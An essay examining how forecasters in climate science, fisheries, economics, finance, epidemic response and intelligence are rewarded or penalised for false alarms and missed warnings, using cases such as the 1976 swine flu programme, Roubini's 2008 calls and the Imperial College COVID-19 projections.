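Ehrlich made a far worse error than NASA did but never became more cautious. One difference is that his critics had no say over his job or his prizes, while NASA depends on politicians of both parties for its budget. If only allies can affect a forecaster's career, a false alarm does it almost no damage, so warning serves the forecaster's interests even when the probability of catastrophe is low. For an agency that needs its opponents' votes, that probability must be much higher.

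### The Himalayan glacier error

The IPCC also has to answer to everyone, as it discovered after exaggerating how quickly Himalayan glaciers would melt. Its 2007 report on the effects of climate change said they were very likely to disappear by 2035 if warming continued at the current rate, but glaciers that size could not melt that fast. The claim came from a report by the campaign group WWF, which had relied on a magazine interview.

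In late 2009, an Indian government paper questioned the IPCC's view of the glaciers, and the IPCC's chairman, Rajendra Pachauri, called the paper "voodoo science". The IPCC admitted its mistake about the glaciers in January 2010. Newspapers around the world covered the mistake, and some critics called for Pachauri to resign, but he stayed for another five years. The United Nations and the IPCC commissioned an outside review by the world's science academies, which recommended changes to the IPCC's management and its handling of errors.

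One sentence in a report of nearly a thousand pages caused all this. The low sea-level projection from the same year drew criticism mainly from other scientists. This suggests that overstatement is penalised more heavily, but the glacier error was also worse. The date was a careless mistake that reviewers had queried before publication, while the sea-level range was a debatable judgement with its main weakness stated.

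The glacier story also broke two months after "Climategate", when hackers published climate scientists' private emails and critics alleged misconduct. Anthony Leiserowitz and colleagues surveyed Americans afterwards and found that Climategate had reduced trust in climate scientists, but mainly among conservatives and people with strongly individualistic values, many of whom were already doubtful.

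### The collapse of the northern cod

Forecasters can also fail to predict an ecological disaster. In 1977 Canada took control of the waters within 200 nautical miles of its coast, and government scientists expected the depleted cod off Newfoundland to recover. They estimated the cod population partly from how much trawlers caught per hour. But cod gather in dense shoals even when few are left, and trawlers were getting better at finding them, so hourly catches stayed high while the population fell.

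Inshore fishermen noticed their own catches shrinking. In 1986 three university biologists working for a fishermen's association concluded that the government was overestimating the stock. Government scientists agreed only in 1989, when they cut their estimate by about half. Their usual rule would then have allowed a catch of 125,000 tonnes, but the fisheries minister allowed 235,000 because a deeper cut would have closed fish plants immediately.

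In July 1992 the government closed the fishery, and some 30,000 people lost their work. The closure was supposed to last two years, but the government did not formally end it until 2024.

Most of the penalty for this error fell on people who hadn't made the forecast. John Crosbie, the minister who announced the closure, faced furious crowds but kept his post until he left politics the following year. No government scientist seems to have lost a job over the estimates, which committees had produced using standard methods. Ransom Myers, one of the government scientists, received an official reprimand, but for telling a reporter that overfishing had destroyed the cod.

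## What do errors cost financial forecasters?

American tornado forecasters raise about seven false alarms for every tornado they miss. Economists, by contrast, miss more recessions than they falsely predict. In 2001 Prakash Loungani, an economist at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), reported that private economists had predicted only two of the 60 recessions of the 1990s a year in advance.

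An, Jalles and Loungani (2018), in *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?*, extended the check to 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. They counted a recession whenever a country's output fell over a calendar year, which happened 153 times, and compared these years with the average forecast of private economists:

| When economists made the forecast | Recessions foreseen | Recessions missed | False alarms |
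|---|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 5 | 148 | 8 |
| October of the year before | 14 | 139 | 18 |
| April of the same year | 84 | 69 | 27 |
| October of the same year | 118 | 35 | 33 |

In forecasts made in April for the following year, misses outnumbered false alarms by more than eighteen to one. Economists predicted none of the 70 recessions before 2008 and only five of the 83 from 2008 on, when some countries, such as Greece, were already in long slumps. The IMF did about as badly, missing 147 of the 153. In a larger count, the London economist Andrew Brigden found that the IMF had predicted four of 469 downturns by the spring of the year before (BNN Bloomberg, 2019).

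These failures aren't all separate, since 40 of the 153 recessions happened in 2009. But the other 113 happened in other years, so one bad year can hardly explain economists' record.

### Are economists afraid to predict a recession?

A growth forecast is a single number, so it can make economists look more complacent than they are. Suppose a country's economy grows by 3% in a normal year and shrinks by 2% in a recession. An economist who sees a 50% chance of recession should forecast growth of 0.5%, the average of the two. Her forecast should fall below zero only if she thinks the chance is above 60%. She may therefore have seen a serious risk of recession and still appear in the table as having missed it.

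Economists' forecasts for recession years, though, were about the same as for any other year until the middle of the year before. If economists had seen such dangers and been willing to say so, their forecasts would have been much lower.

An and colleagues lean "to some extent" towards the first explanation because economists also missed booms. If economists were only afraid of being wrong about a recession, they should have predicted booms better. That is decent evidence against a special penalty for gloom, but not against herding, since a forecaster who is afraid to leave the consensus will miss extremes in both directions. In December of a boom year, forecasts were still about 1.5 percentage points too low. Most of the year was over by then, so lack of information can't easily explain the error, though statisticians do revise growth figures later.

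Economists also tended to change their forecasts in small steps. When the average forecast moved by one point between October and the following April, it typically moved another 0.35 points in the same direction by the next October. If economists had used all their information the first time, nobody could have predicted the second revision. Some of this can happen even if no forecaster is reluctant to revise, because forecasters get the news at different times and the average moves gradually. In recession years the pattern mostly disappeared.

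The errors of the IMF and the private economists were almost identical, with a correlation above 0.9. IMF economists don't have to sell their research, but they have other reasons to be cautious, so the similarity doesn't necessarily mean that incentives matter little. In 2011 the IMF's own evaluation office investigated why the organisation had failed to warn of the financial crisis. It partly blamed groupthink, and reported that several senior staff thought strong contrarian views could "ruin one's career".

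Officials also have a more respectable reason for silence, which is that a central banker who says a bank may collapse can cause the collapse by frightening its depositors. Y2K engineers, by contrast, could prevent the failure they warned about. Even a false alarm about a bank might come true, and the official who raised it would be blamed. This makes C, the cost of a warning to society, much higher than the cost of the precautions alone. The risk is a good reason not to name a bank in public, but a weak reason to avoid forecasting slower growth.

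Lack of information probably explains most of forecasters' failure to predict recessions a year ahead, since even people with money at stake rarely see one coming. Incentives more plausibly explain why forecasters are slow to revise their predictions afterwards. The evidence isn't good enough to show precisely how much each contributes.

### Who loses their job?

Studies of stock analysts give more direct evidence about penalties, because researchers can compare an analyst's forecasts with her later career. Most of these analysts work for brokerages and forecast the profits of particular companies.

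Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, found that inaccurate forecasts were more likely to end the careers of inexperienced analysts than of experienced ones. Bold forecasts, meaning those far from the consensus, also posed a greater career risk to inexperienced analysts, even after adjusting for accuracy. An inexperienced analyst is therefore safer making an error that most others share than making an equally large error alone, and inexperienced analysts did stay closer to the consensus.

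This supports the theory that reputation leads to herding, but a bold forecast can be either gloomy or cheerful. Hong and Kubik (2003) found in *Analyzing the Analysts* that accurate analysts were more likely to move to a prestigious brokerage, but that among equally accurate analysts, the optimists did better. When analysts covered a company whose shares their employer had helped to sell, their careers depended less on accuracy and more on optimism. The same was true of analysts in general during the stock market mania of the late 1990s.

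Herding can't explain this preference for optimism. Brokerages make money when people buy shares, so they have a reason to reward analysts who encourage buying, whether or not their forecasts are right. The penalty for pessimism was therefore highest during the mania, when a warning would have been most useful to investors.

Fund managers have similar incentives, although they invest money themselves. The economist Steven Levitt told Freakonomics, a radio programme, that a pension fund manager can't be faulted much for a bad prediction if everyone else made it too. Tony Dye, the chief investment officer of the London firm Phillips & Drew, went against the crowd from the mid-1990s, arguing that shares were overpriced and keeping a large part of his clients' money in cash while the market rose. Clients left, newspapers called him "Dr Doom", and he departed in March 2000, just before the technology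 bubble burst. His view of technology shares was right, but a client who had followed it from the beginning would have missed years of gains.

### Rajan's warning and the people who missed the crisis

In August 2005 central bankers met at Jackson Hole, Wyoming, to honour Alan Greenspan, who was about to retire as chairman of the US Federal Reserve. Raghuram Rajan, then the IMF's chief economist, argued in a paper he gave there that financial development might have made the world riskier, partly because of fund managers' incentives. Their pay encouraged them to take risks that produced steady profits in most years and enormous losses in a few. They also had reason to copy one another, since a manager who does what everyone else does can't fall behind them. He warned that if losses came, banks might stop lending to each other, as they did in 2007 and 2008.

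Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, called the paper's premise "largely misguided", and most of the other speakers were also critical. Rajan later wrote that he had felt like an early Christian among half-starved lions.

The hostility did Rajan's career no visible harm. He returned to a professorship in Chicago, won a major business book prize in 2010 for a book on the crisis, and ran India's central bank from 2013 to 2016. He was unusually well placed to take the risk, because he was already eminent and had a university job to return to. He had also described a danger without giving a date or a probability, so a few more quiet years would not have proved him wrong. A junior economist at a bank who said the same thing might have fared worse.

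The economists who missed the crisis did not suffer much either. Ben Bernanke, Greenspan's successor, told Congress in March 2007 that the damage from risky mortgages was likely to be contained. Three years later the Senate gave him a second term by 70 votes to 30, the most opposition any chairman had faced until then, and in 2022 he shared a Nobel prize for research on banking crises. Summers became President Obama's chief economic adviser in 2009. These are famous people with other achievements, so they may not be typical. There seems to be no systematic study of what happened to the careers of ordinary economists who missed the crisis.

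Economists as a group did lose standing. *Truth or precision?*, a paper on the failure to predict the crisis, opens by describing a "credibility crisis" and cites the journalist Tim Harford's conclusion that there is little point in asking an economist what will happen next year. By 2010 an economist at a regional Federal Reserve bank was publicly complaining about bloggers who thought they could do macroeconomics without a doctorate (Moore 2010, *It's hard out here for an economist*).

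In 2009, a group of eminent economists and other experts wrote to Queen Elizabeth II, who had asked why nobody had noticed the financial crisis coming. They said it was mainly "a failure of the collective imagination of many bright people". They may well be right, but economists also have little reason to take a personal risk to prevent another such failure when thousands of them share the loss of reputation.

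### Forecasters who want publicity

Commentators and independent consultants have an incentive to depart from the consensus, because a forecast that matches everyone else's won't attract clients. In 1999 David Laster, Paul Bennett and In Sun Geoum compared forecasters in a monthly survey of American economists by type of employer. Those at independent firms, who had most to gain from publicity, strayed furthest from the consensus, while those at banks and industrial companies stayed closer to it.

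Lamont's *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters* (final version 2002) found that economists in *Business Week*'s annual survey made more radical and less accurate forecasts as they grew older. With each extra decade of experience, their growth forecasts moved another 0.22 percentage points from the consensus, according to *The University of Chicago Magazine*. The change was concentrated among 11 people who had started firms named after themselves, while those who stayed with one employer changed little. Lamont's explanation was that firm owners want publicity more.

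The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia runs a similar survey in which forecasters are anonymous to the public. *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (1997) reports that the survey's data contradict Lamont's result. This difference would be expected if experienced forecasters exaggerate to get their names in the newspapers. Lamont's effect is also quite small. An economist who forecasts growth of 2% instead of 2.5% is unlikely to be invited onto television to discuss an economic collapse.

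### Is a famous hit a sign of skill?

A commentator who predicts something dramatic benefits because people remember correct forecasts more than wrong ones. Levitt points out that someone who foresaw the financial crisis will mention it constantly, but nobody gains much from listing the 118 other predictions she got wrong. His mother, a self-proclaimed psychic, predicted a stock market crash every year, was right twice in fifteen years, and talked a lot about those two predictions.

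Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, argue that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgement. In their model, forecasters see equally good evidence but use it differently. Extreme outcomes are rare, so evidence that points to one is often misleading. A good forecaster allows for this by moving her forecast towards the average, while a rash forecaster takes the evidence at face value.

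For example, suppose that half the variation in the evidence is noise, so the careful forecaster predicts a change half as large as the evidence suggests. An outcome counts as extreme if it is more than two standard deviations above average, which happens about one time in 44. In the long run, the two forecasters would have these records:

| | Careful forecaster | Rash forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme outcomes she predicts | 6% | 64% |
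| Extreme predictions that prove wrong | 39% | 82% |
| Average error, in standard deviations | 0.56 | 0.80 |

The rash forecaster correctly predicts about ten times as many extreme outcomes, but her errors are over 40% larger on average. If half of all forecasters are rash, a forecaster who has just predicted an extreme outcome correctly has a 91% chance of being rash.

Her warnings are still useful. They come true 18% of the time, far above the usual rate of about 2%, which might easily justify a cheap precaution. But the careful forecaster has the same evidence. If she gave the probability of an extreme outcome along with her best guess, the public would get the warning without the exaggeration.

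The conclusion also depends on all forecasters having equally good evidence. If some forecasters know much more than others, and the less informed ones don't make more extreme predictions than the experts, a correct extreme prediction is good evidence of skill.

Denrell and Fang tested their argument with two laboratory experiments and with real forecasts. Denrell (2013) explains in *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* that people in the laboratory who made wild predictions that came true were on average the worst forecasters. The real forecasts came from seven half-yearly *Wall Street Journal* surveys of about 50 economists, from mid-2002 to mid-2005. An outcome counted as extreme if it was more than 20% above or below the average forecast. Economists who correctly predicted more of the extreme outcomes tended to have larger errors overall, with a correlation of 0.53. The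 economist who correctly predicted the most, six, had the worst overall record, with an average error of 41.5%, compared with 17.4% for the others.

Denrell gives the example of Sung Won Sohn, who came closest in the last survey because he correctly expected high inflation. Sohn said he got the idea from a jeans manufacturer who couldn't keep up with demand for $250 jeans. In the two previous surveys, he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55. Two decades later, The Wall Street Journal congratulated him and four others on their forecasts for 2024. One more success doesn't prove much either, but it is a reason not to dismiss him as someone who was right only once.

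A reviewer on Daily Speculations, an investors' blog, objects that three years of data is very little and that the method guarantees the result. Economists who often make extreme forecasts will have more extreme hits and larger errors. This is true, but it is also Denrell and Fang's point, since people who admire a forecaster for her hits will tend to choose someone who makes many extreme forecasts. We can't tell from the data how to judge someone who has made only one extreme forecast and got it right.

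A more serious limitation is that the "extreme" outcomes weren't very extreme. Short-term American interest rates were around 1% in 2003, so an outcome only 0.2 percentage points away from the average forecast could count as extreme. Forecasting such small surprises badly may have little to do with foreseeing a financial crisis.

### Roubini before and after 2008

Nouriel Roubini, an economist at New York University, is the best-known forecaster of the 2008 crisis. In September 2006 he told an audience at the IMF that a collapse in house prices would lead to mortgage defaults, trouble for the banks and a deep recession. The moderator joked that people might need a stiff drink. Loungani, who had invited him, later told the *New York Times* that Roubini "sounded like a madman in 2006" but was a prophet when he came back in 2007.

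Journalists had also been sceptical. In a column on the website of the radio station WBAA (2012), one of them recalls deciding that it was probably best to ignore Roubini's view. Just before the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, the journalist dismissed a similar warning from Richard Wolff without checking it with other economists, because Wolff was a Marxist. After the crisis, he writes, it became popular to search for gloomy forecasts that had come true.

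Roubini's critics say he was bound to be right eventually. Eric Tyson, a financial writer quoted in InvestmentNews' *Nouriel Roubini*, said Roubini had predicted a recession every year from 2004 to 2008. Countries in An and colleagues' data were in recession about 12% of the time. At that rate, someone who predicted a recession five years in a row would have a 47% chance of being right at least once. According to Crossing Wall Street's *Roubini’s Real Track Record*, his 2004 warning was about foreign lenders abandoning American debt, which didn't happen.

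He still deserves considerable credit for 2006, because he explained how the crisis would develop and much of it followed his description. That is far less likely to happen by luck than a recession in one year out of five.

Roubini remained famous despite several errors that were easy to check. In October 2008 he said the government would have to close the markets for a week or two, according to Institutional Economics' *Roubini*. In January 2009 he predicted that oil would stay below $40 a barrel all year, but it ended the year just under $80. In March he said the S&P 500, an index of American shares, would fall below 600 that year, but it finished above 1,115, according to an article quoted on Econlib. An investor who sold in March because of that forecast would have missed one of the fastest recoveries in the market's history.

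Nouriel Roubini gave dates for predictions in 2009 and was wrong. His reputation probably survived because the public remembered his warning about the crisis and hardly noticed his other forecasts. *What Exactly Is Nouriel Roubini Good For?* (RealClearMarkets, 2010) offered a different explanation, that he would last because he was clever enough not to give dates. It contrasted him with Elaine Garzarelli, who became famous for predicting the crash of October 1987 and later faded from view.

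Nouriel Roubini told Institutional Investor that in his business one right call a few years ago "doesn't matter", because clients expect him to be right all the time. Yet his website still opens with his warning from 2006.

### Whitney's municipal bonds

Meredith Whitney's fame did not protect her in the same way. In October 2007, when she was a little-known bank analyst, she said that Citigroup would probably have to cut its dividend. Citigroup's shares fell sharply the next day, its chief executive resigned within a week, and the bank cut the dividend in January. Whitney became a celebrity and started her own firm.

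In December 2010 she told the television programme *60 Minutes* that 50 to 100 or more American cities, counties and other local borrowers could default on sizeable debts, and that the defaults would total hundreds of billions of dollars. She said this would be something to worry about within the next twelve months. Investors pulled billions of dollars out of municipal bond funds. Nothing close to her forecast happened in 2011, and municipal bonds returned more than 10% that year. Detroit went bankrupt in 2013 and Puerto Rico defaulted on a much larger debt a few years later, but both came after the twelve months she had named.

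Bond managers and local officials criticised Whitney harshly, and journalists brought up the prediction for years. The hedge fund she opened in 2013 lost money and closed within two years, after its main investor tried to withdraw. Those losses alone would have been enough to close it, so it is hard to tell how much the municipal forecast harmed her.

Whitney's case is an exception to Levitt's claim that nobody gains from bringing up a bad prediction. She had attacked a market worth about $3 trillion, and the people who sold and managed its bonds had a strong incentive to remind investors that she was wrong. Roubini faced no such organised opposition over his bad forecasts about oil and shares. Whitney had also staked her reputation on one prominent prediction with a size and an approximate date, whereas Roubini's errors were scattered among dozens of other forecasts.

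## What do errors cost those who forecast epidemics?

The officials who warned of swine flu in 1976 had the support of nearly every leading American expert, unlike Meredith Whitney, who made her forecast about municipal bonds almost alone. Even so, the official who had pushed hardest lost his job within a year.

### The swine flu programme of 1976

*The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978) gives the fullest account. Joseph Califano commissioned the inquiry after he became US health secretary in 1977. In January 1976, army recruits at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill, and one who refused to go to hospital died after an overnight hike. The federal Center for Disease Control (CDC) found that he and three others had a flu that normally infected pigs. Experts linked it to the 1918 virus, which had killed about 500,000 Americans. Blood tests suggested that up to 500 recruits had caught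 it, so it could pass from person to person, but investigators found no sign of it spreading outside the camp.

When the CDC's vaccine advisers met on 10 March, most of them privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, but nobody said a number aloud. The warnings then became stronger as they moved up the government. David Sencer, the CDC's director, wrote a memo that called widespread swine flu "a strong possibility". Califano's predecessor, David Mathews, told the budget office that the virus was projected to kill a million Americans that year.

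CDC staff expected blame either way. People would be angry about not getting their injections in time if a pandemic came, and would accuse the CDC of crying wolf if it didn't. But underestimating the threat seemed worse. One official imagined the public learning, after many deaths, that the government had made a vaccine and left it in the refrigerator. Mathews thought no politician could tell voters that a risk of 2% or 5% had been too low to act on.

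Reuel Stallones, one of the advisers, described the choice as a table of four outcomes, with or without a pandemic and with or without a programme. In his view, public health suffered in only one of them, a pandemic without a programme. This assumes that a false alarm has no downside, so any risk above zero justifies action.

On 24 March President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate every American. Vaccinations began on 1 October, and by mid-December more than 40 million people had been vaccinated, twice as many as in any earlier flu season. Swine flu had not come back, but doctors had begun to report cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis, among vaccinated people. Vaccination seemed to make the condition eleven times more likely, although the risk was only about one in 105,000, and the risk of dying from it one in two million. For 40 million people, that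 comes to about 380 cases and 20 deaths. The government suspended the programme on 16 December.

Califano removed Sencer in February 1977. His team thought that swine flu had made Sencer less effective and that ten years in the post was long enough. Sencer might have had to leave anyway, since a new president had just taken office. The news leaked during a televised meeting at which Sencer was speaking, and many reporters who saw the two men talking assumed that Califano was firing him on the spot, but Sencer had known for three days. He later ran New York City's health department.

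### Was the decision wrong, or only the outcome?

Suppose a pandemic had a 2% chance of happening, the lowest of the advisers' estimates, and would have killed 70,000 Americans, roughly as many as the 1957 pandemic did. A vaccine that prevented half of those deaths would have saved 700 lives on average, at a cost of less than $200,000 each. Its side effects, which no senior official had planned for, would have killed about 100 people if everyone had taken it. On these figures the programme was better than doing nothing, and people who condemn it just because no pandemic came are showing outcome bias.

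But Ford could have ordered the vaccine in March and decided later whether to inject it. The order couldn't wait because vaccine makers grew the virus in hens' eggs and were about to slaughter the roosters they needed. One adviser asked what evidence would lead the CDC to store the vaccine instead of using it, and nobody answered him. Neustadt and Fineberg conclude that the government should have started production at once but waited for another outbreak before vaccinating everyone.

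Sencer's staff had rejected this idea because immunity takes two weeks to develop, by which time flu could have spread throughout a city. Sceptical state officials replied that they could have vaccinated people within two months of a new outbreak. In *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006), Sencer and his former colleague Millar accept that the decision deserves serious debate, but argue that it is "better to err on the side of overreaction than underreaction" when lives are at stake. They add that in 1918 widespread outbreaks came months after the first one, so a quiet spring would have been weak evidence that no epidemic was coming.

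That is a good reply for March but a weaker one for October, when the southern hemisphere's winter had passed without swine flu. The government's real mistake was never saying what would make it change its mind. This criticism would be just as valid if the virus had returned that November.

### The World Health Organization in 2009

In spring 2009 another swine flu virus appeared in Mexico and the United States. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared a pandemic on 11 June, after 74 countries had confirmed cases. Several European governments had signed contracts to buy vaccine as soon as the WHO declared a pandemic. Most infections turned out to be mild. Laboratories had confirmed about 18,000 deaths by April 2010, and a later estimate put the true number between 150,000 and 575,000. That is similar to the number of deaths in an ordinary flu season, although far more of the victims were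 young.

The most prominent attack on WHO came from the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE), a body of legislators from across the continent. In *The handling of the H1N1 pandemic*, the Assembly's rapporteur, Flynn (2010), complained of wasted public money and unjustified fear. He also suspected that drug companies had influenced WHO, which refused to name the members of its emergency committee. In the same week the BMJ, a medical journal, reported that scientists who had helped write WHO's pandemic guidance had done paid work for makers of flu drugs. PACE (2010) endorsed Flynn's conclusions and said that WHO had "vastly overrated" the danger. The vote was 60 to 1, according to IP-Watch's *WHO flu misconduct debate polarising as independent review advances* (2010), though the Assembly had 318 seats.

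WHO was right in 2009 that a new flu virus would spread around the world. When Margaret Chan, its director-general, declared a pandemic that June, she said she expected it to be moderate. But until May, a page on WHO's website had described flu pandemics as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness". Staff removed those words without explanation, and critics concluded that WHO had relaxed its criteria so that it could declare a pandemic.

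Two Canadian doctors quoted by Inside Story gave a less sinister explanation, blaming WHO's rigid attachment to its existing plans. Klaus Stöhr, who led WHO's pandemic planning until 2007, said those plans had always assumed a severe event. The pandemic declaration therefore set off a response designed for a much deadlier disease than the one that had arrived.

Harvey Fineberg, who had co-written the swine flu inquiry three decades earlier, chaired WHO's own review, which took a similar view. The review, *Strengthening Response to Pandemics and Other Public-Health Emergencies* (2011), found "no evidence of malfeasance" but criticised WHO for never giving a clear measure of the pandemic's severity, adding to the confusion over the definition, and keeping the names of the committee's members secret. Critics had some reason to distrust the review because WHO had commissioned it, but outside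 experts wrote it and took evidence in public. They also warned that the world was still ill-prepared for a severe pandemic.

WHO lost some public trust, but its leaders lost very little. Chan won a second term in 2012 without an opponent. Keiji Fukuda, her adviser on the pandemic, had told PACE that a moderate pandemic with plenty of vaccine was better than a severe one with too little. That reasoning is sound if the aim is to save lives, but it also suits an official who fears blame. Flynn warned that policymakers in this position may choose whatever protects them from accusations, even if it isn't the best solution.

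### The Ebola projection of 2014

In September 2014 the CDC projected that, without further intervention or changes in people's behaviour, Liberia and Sierra Leone could have 1.4 million cases of Ebola by 20 January 2015. The same report projected that the epidemic would be almost over by January if 70% of patients were treated or isolated in ways that stopped them infecting others. The whole West African epidemic ended with about 28,600 cases, so the 1.4 million figure is often remembered as a wild exaggeration.

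This could be an example of the preparedness paradox, but some evidence supports the CDC's critics. Infections in Liberia began to fall before most of the treatment centres built by the American military had opened, and nine of the eleven never treated an Ebola patient. Liberians had already changed how they cared for the sick and buried the dead. The projection excluded such changes too, so the low number of cases doesn't refute it, but it does suggest that "no further intervention" was never likely. The CDC's director, Tom Frieden, stayed in his post until 2017.

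### Who warned of COVID-19, and who reassured?

Some of the first people to warn of COVID-19 were punished before anyone could know that they were right. On 3 January 2020 police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, an eye doctor, for telling colleagues about an illness that resembled SARS. He died of COVID-19 on 7 February, and the authorities withdrew the reprimand in March. On 25 February Nancy Messonnier, a senior CDC official, told Americans to prepare for severe disruption to their lives. Share prices fell, President Trump was reportedly furious, and she soon stopped appearing at public briefings.

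People who didn't answer to a government had less to fear. Zeynep Tufekci, a sociologist who urged Americans in February 2020 to prepare for COVID-19, later became a *New York Times* columnist and a finalist for a Pulitzer Prize.

Many early reports were reassuring. On 14 January 2020, WHO passed on a Chinese finding of no clear evidence that the virus spread between people. *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction* (Alexander, 2020) collects examples from the American press. Vox asked in a tweet whether this would be a deadly pandemic and answered "No", and the Daily Beast called flu "the real threat". Vox later deleted its tweet, but no prominent journalist seems to have lost a job over such reports. Trump, who had said in January that the virus was "totally under control", lost the election that November, perhaps partly because of the pandemic, but won the next one.

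Some people later took more credit than they deserved. *Did LessWrong call covid 19 early*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes the belief that members of LessWrong, a website about reasoning, gave especially early warnings. Shops in several North American cities had sold out of masks before the first relevant post appeared on LessWrong. Aaronson, a computer scientist who received a worried email on 4 February, admits in *On "armchair epidemiology"* that he did too little about the warnings he heard.

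### Acting on a 10% chance

Alexander argues that the main failure in early 2020 was treating "probably not" as "no", rather than poor prediction. On 20 February a group of superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments, gave only a 3% chance of at least 200,000 cases a month later, but there were more than 200,000. Alexander reasons that if even they missed it, other people can hardly be blamed for not knowing. But he thinks a journalist whose sources saw a 10% chance of catastrophe should have put that in the headline.

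Alexander holds up Kelsey Piper as a model. She wrote in early February that the virus "likely won't be a nightmare pandemic" but still could be, and urged readers to stock up on food. Her advice was right even though her best guess was wrong. Tufekci warned in 2014 that there could be a million cases of Ebola. Alexander doesn't count this as a failed forecast, because she had said only that the danger was serious enough to prepare for.

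He is right that a small chance of disaster can justify action, but he doesn't show that the reassuring experts believed the chance was as high as 10%. He thinks a lower number would have been hard to defend when Wuhan was already under lockdown. If experts believed it was 1%, they did fail at prediction. The superforecasters' 3% chance of 200,000 infections by 20 March doesn't settle the question, since a virus could infect fewer people by then and still cause a pandemic later.

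A 10% chance of a pandemic justifies some precautions but not others. Suppose the pandemic would do $10 trillion of damage. Spending $10 billion on tests and masks that prevented 2% of the damage would be worthwhile at any risk above 5%. A lockdown that cost $1 trillion and prevented half the damage would be worthwhile only at a risk above 20%. At 10%, a government should buy the tests and masks and be ready to do more, much as President Ford could have stored the swine flu vaccine in 1976. But it can't wait long once cases are doubling every few days.

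### The Imperial College projections

On 16 March 2020, Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial College London projected 510,000 deaths in Britain and 2.2 million in the United States if governments did nothing and nobody changed their behaviour. In the same report, the team called that scenario unlikely and projected about 250,000 British deaths under moderate measures and fewer than 50,000 in some scenarios with strict ones.

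Many people treated the figure of 510,000 deaths as an unconditional prediction. On 25 March, two days after Britain's lockdown began, Ferguson told members of Parliament that deaths might stay below 20,000. Critics accused him of abandoning his forecast, but he was describing what might happen under a different policy. The reassuring figure proved to be the worse estimate, since more than 40,000 people died in the first wave alone and about 230,000 had died in the United Kingdom by 2023.

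When a forecast's condition never comes true, people can check only the assumptions behind it. Ferguson's team assumed that the virus would kill about 0.9% of the people it infected in Britain, and antibody surveys later gave almost the same figure for England's first wave. The assumption about behaviour was weaker, because people stay at home when they see others dying, whatever the government does. The forecast of 510,000 deaths was a reasonable estimate of the danger but a poor guide to what would have happened under a milder policy. Ferguson resigned from the government's scientific advisory group that May because he had broken lockdown rules, not because of the forecast.

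### What the inquiries found

After COVID-19, official inquiries mostly criticised governments for doing too little. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, in 2024, found that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic because its plans centred on flu. Its second, in 2025, described the response as "too little, too late" and February 2020 as a lost month. It also said locking down a week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England's first wave. In 2021 an international panel concluded that WHO could have declared an emergency on 22 January 2020 instead of 30 January.

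The figure of 23,000 comes from a model, so it depends on assumptions, just as Ferguson's 510,000 does. Inquiries are also prone to hindsight, but some of the British criticism relies only on what ministers knew at the time. Wuhan had been locked down since 23 January, yet Boris Johnson, the prime minister, did not chair a meeting of the government's emergency committee on the virus until 2 March.

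These findings came too late to be much of a penalty. Johnson had left office in 2022 over other scandals. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, kept his post and received a knighthood.

### Does one false alarm slow the next response?

Neustadt and Fineberg expected people to accuse the CDC of crying wolf the next time it issued a warning. In 1978 the government asked for $15 million to vaccinate people at high risk from a new "Russian" flu. Some members of Congress scoffed that the plan came "from the same folks who brought us swine flu". But the Russian virus was mild, and another group in Congress was holding up the plan over who would be liable for side effects.

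A writer in The Hedgehog Review (2020) calls the 1976 programme perhaps the most memorable case study taught to students at Harvard's school of government. The programme may also have improved preparation. According to *Pandemic Influenza Planning, United States, 1978–2008*, American officials before 1976 mostly began planning only once a new virus appeared.

WHO declared Ebola an emergency in August 2014, more than four months after Guinea confirmed its outbreak, and some commentators blamed the delay on the criticism WHO had received in 2009. But internal documents obtained by the Associated Press show that officials worried a declaration would anger African governments, damage their economies or disrupt the pilgrimage to Mecca. Fear of another false alarm may also have influenced them, but the documents contain little evidence of it.

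In 2009 France ordered 94 million doses of flu vaccine and used fewer than a tenth of them, and the press ridiculed its health minister, Roselyne Bachelot. By early 2020 the state's stock of surgical masks had fallen from about a billion to 117 million. The ridicule may have contributed to this decline, but France had also made employers responsible for their own masks in 2013, and many of the old masks had deteriorated. A memo from before 2020 in which an official cited the waste of 2009 as a reason not to buy masks would be much better evidence of the ridicule's effect than the timing is.

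Real epidemics seem to have made Taiwan and South Korea faster to respond to later ones. Taiwan, which had suffered badly from SARS in 2003, began checking passengers from Wuhan on 31 December 2019. South Korea had an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus, in 2015, and afterwards changed its law so that laboratories could use new tests quickly. But comparing countries doesn't show whether false alarms make them slower, because nearly every country had the same false alarm in 2009, which leaves too few without one for comparison.

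## What do errors cost intelligence analysts?

Intelligence analysts, who warn governments about war and terrorism, face an extreme form of the preparedness paradox because an enemy, unlike a virus, may call off an attack after seeing the other side prepare. The psychologists Tetlock and Mellers (2011) point out in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies* that the attacks of 11 September 2001 would not have happened if anyone had known enough to act beforehand.

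### Are surprise attacks inevitable?

*Analysis, War, and Decision* (Betts, 1978) makes the classic argument that no agency can reliably prevent surprise attacks. An agency can reduce the risk of surprise by warning more readily. But most of the extra warnings will be false, and leaders will pay less attention to each one, so the agency may end up no better off. Betts found similar drawbacks in other remedies. An agency can appoint a devil's advocate to dispute the prevailing view, for example, but colleagues soon learn to ignore someone whose job is to disagree. Betts also thought leaders made most of the worst mistakes, often by dismissing analysts who were right.

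His argument implies that some surprise attacks will succeed, but not that any particular one was unavoidable. Erik Dahl, a former American naval intelligence officer, compared successful surprise attacks with attacks that intelligence helped defeat. He concluded in 2013 that leaders act on a warning if it is specific and they already take the danger seriously. In 1942, for instance, American codebreakers worked out that the Japanese fleet would strike Midway, and the US Navy was waiting there.

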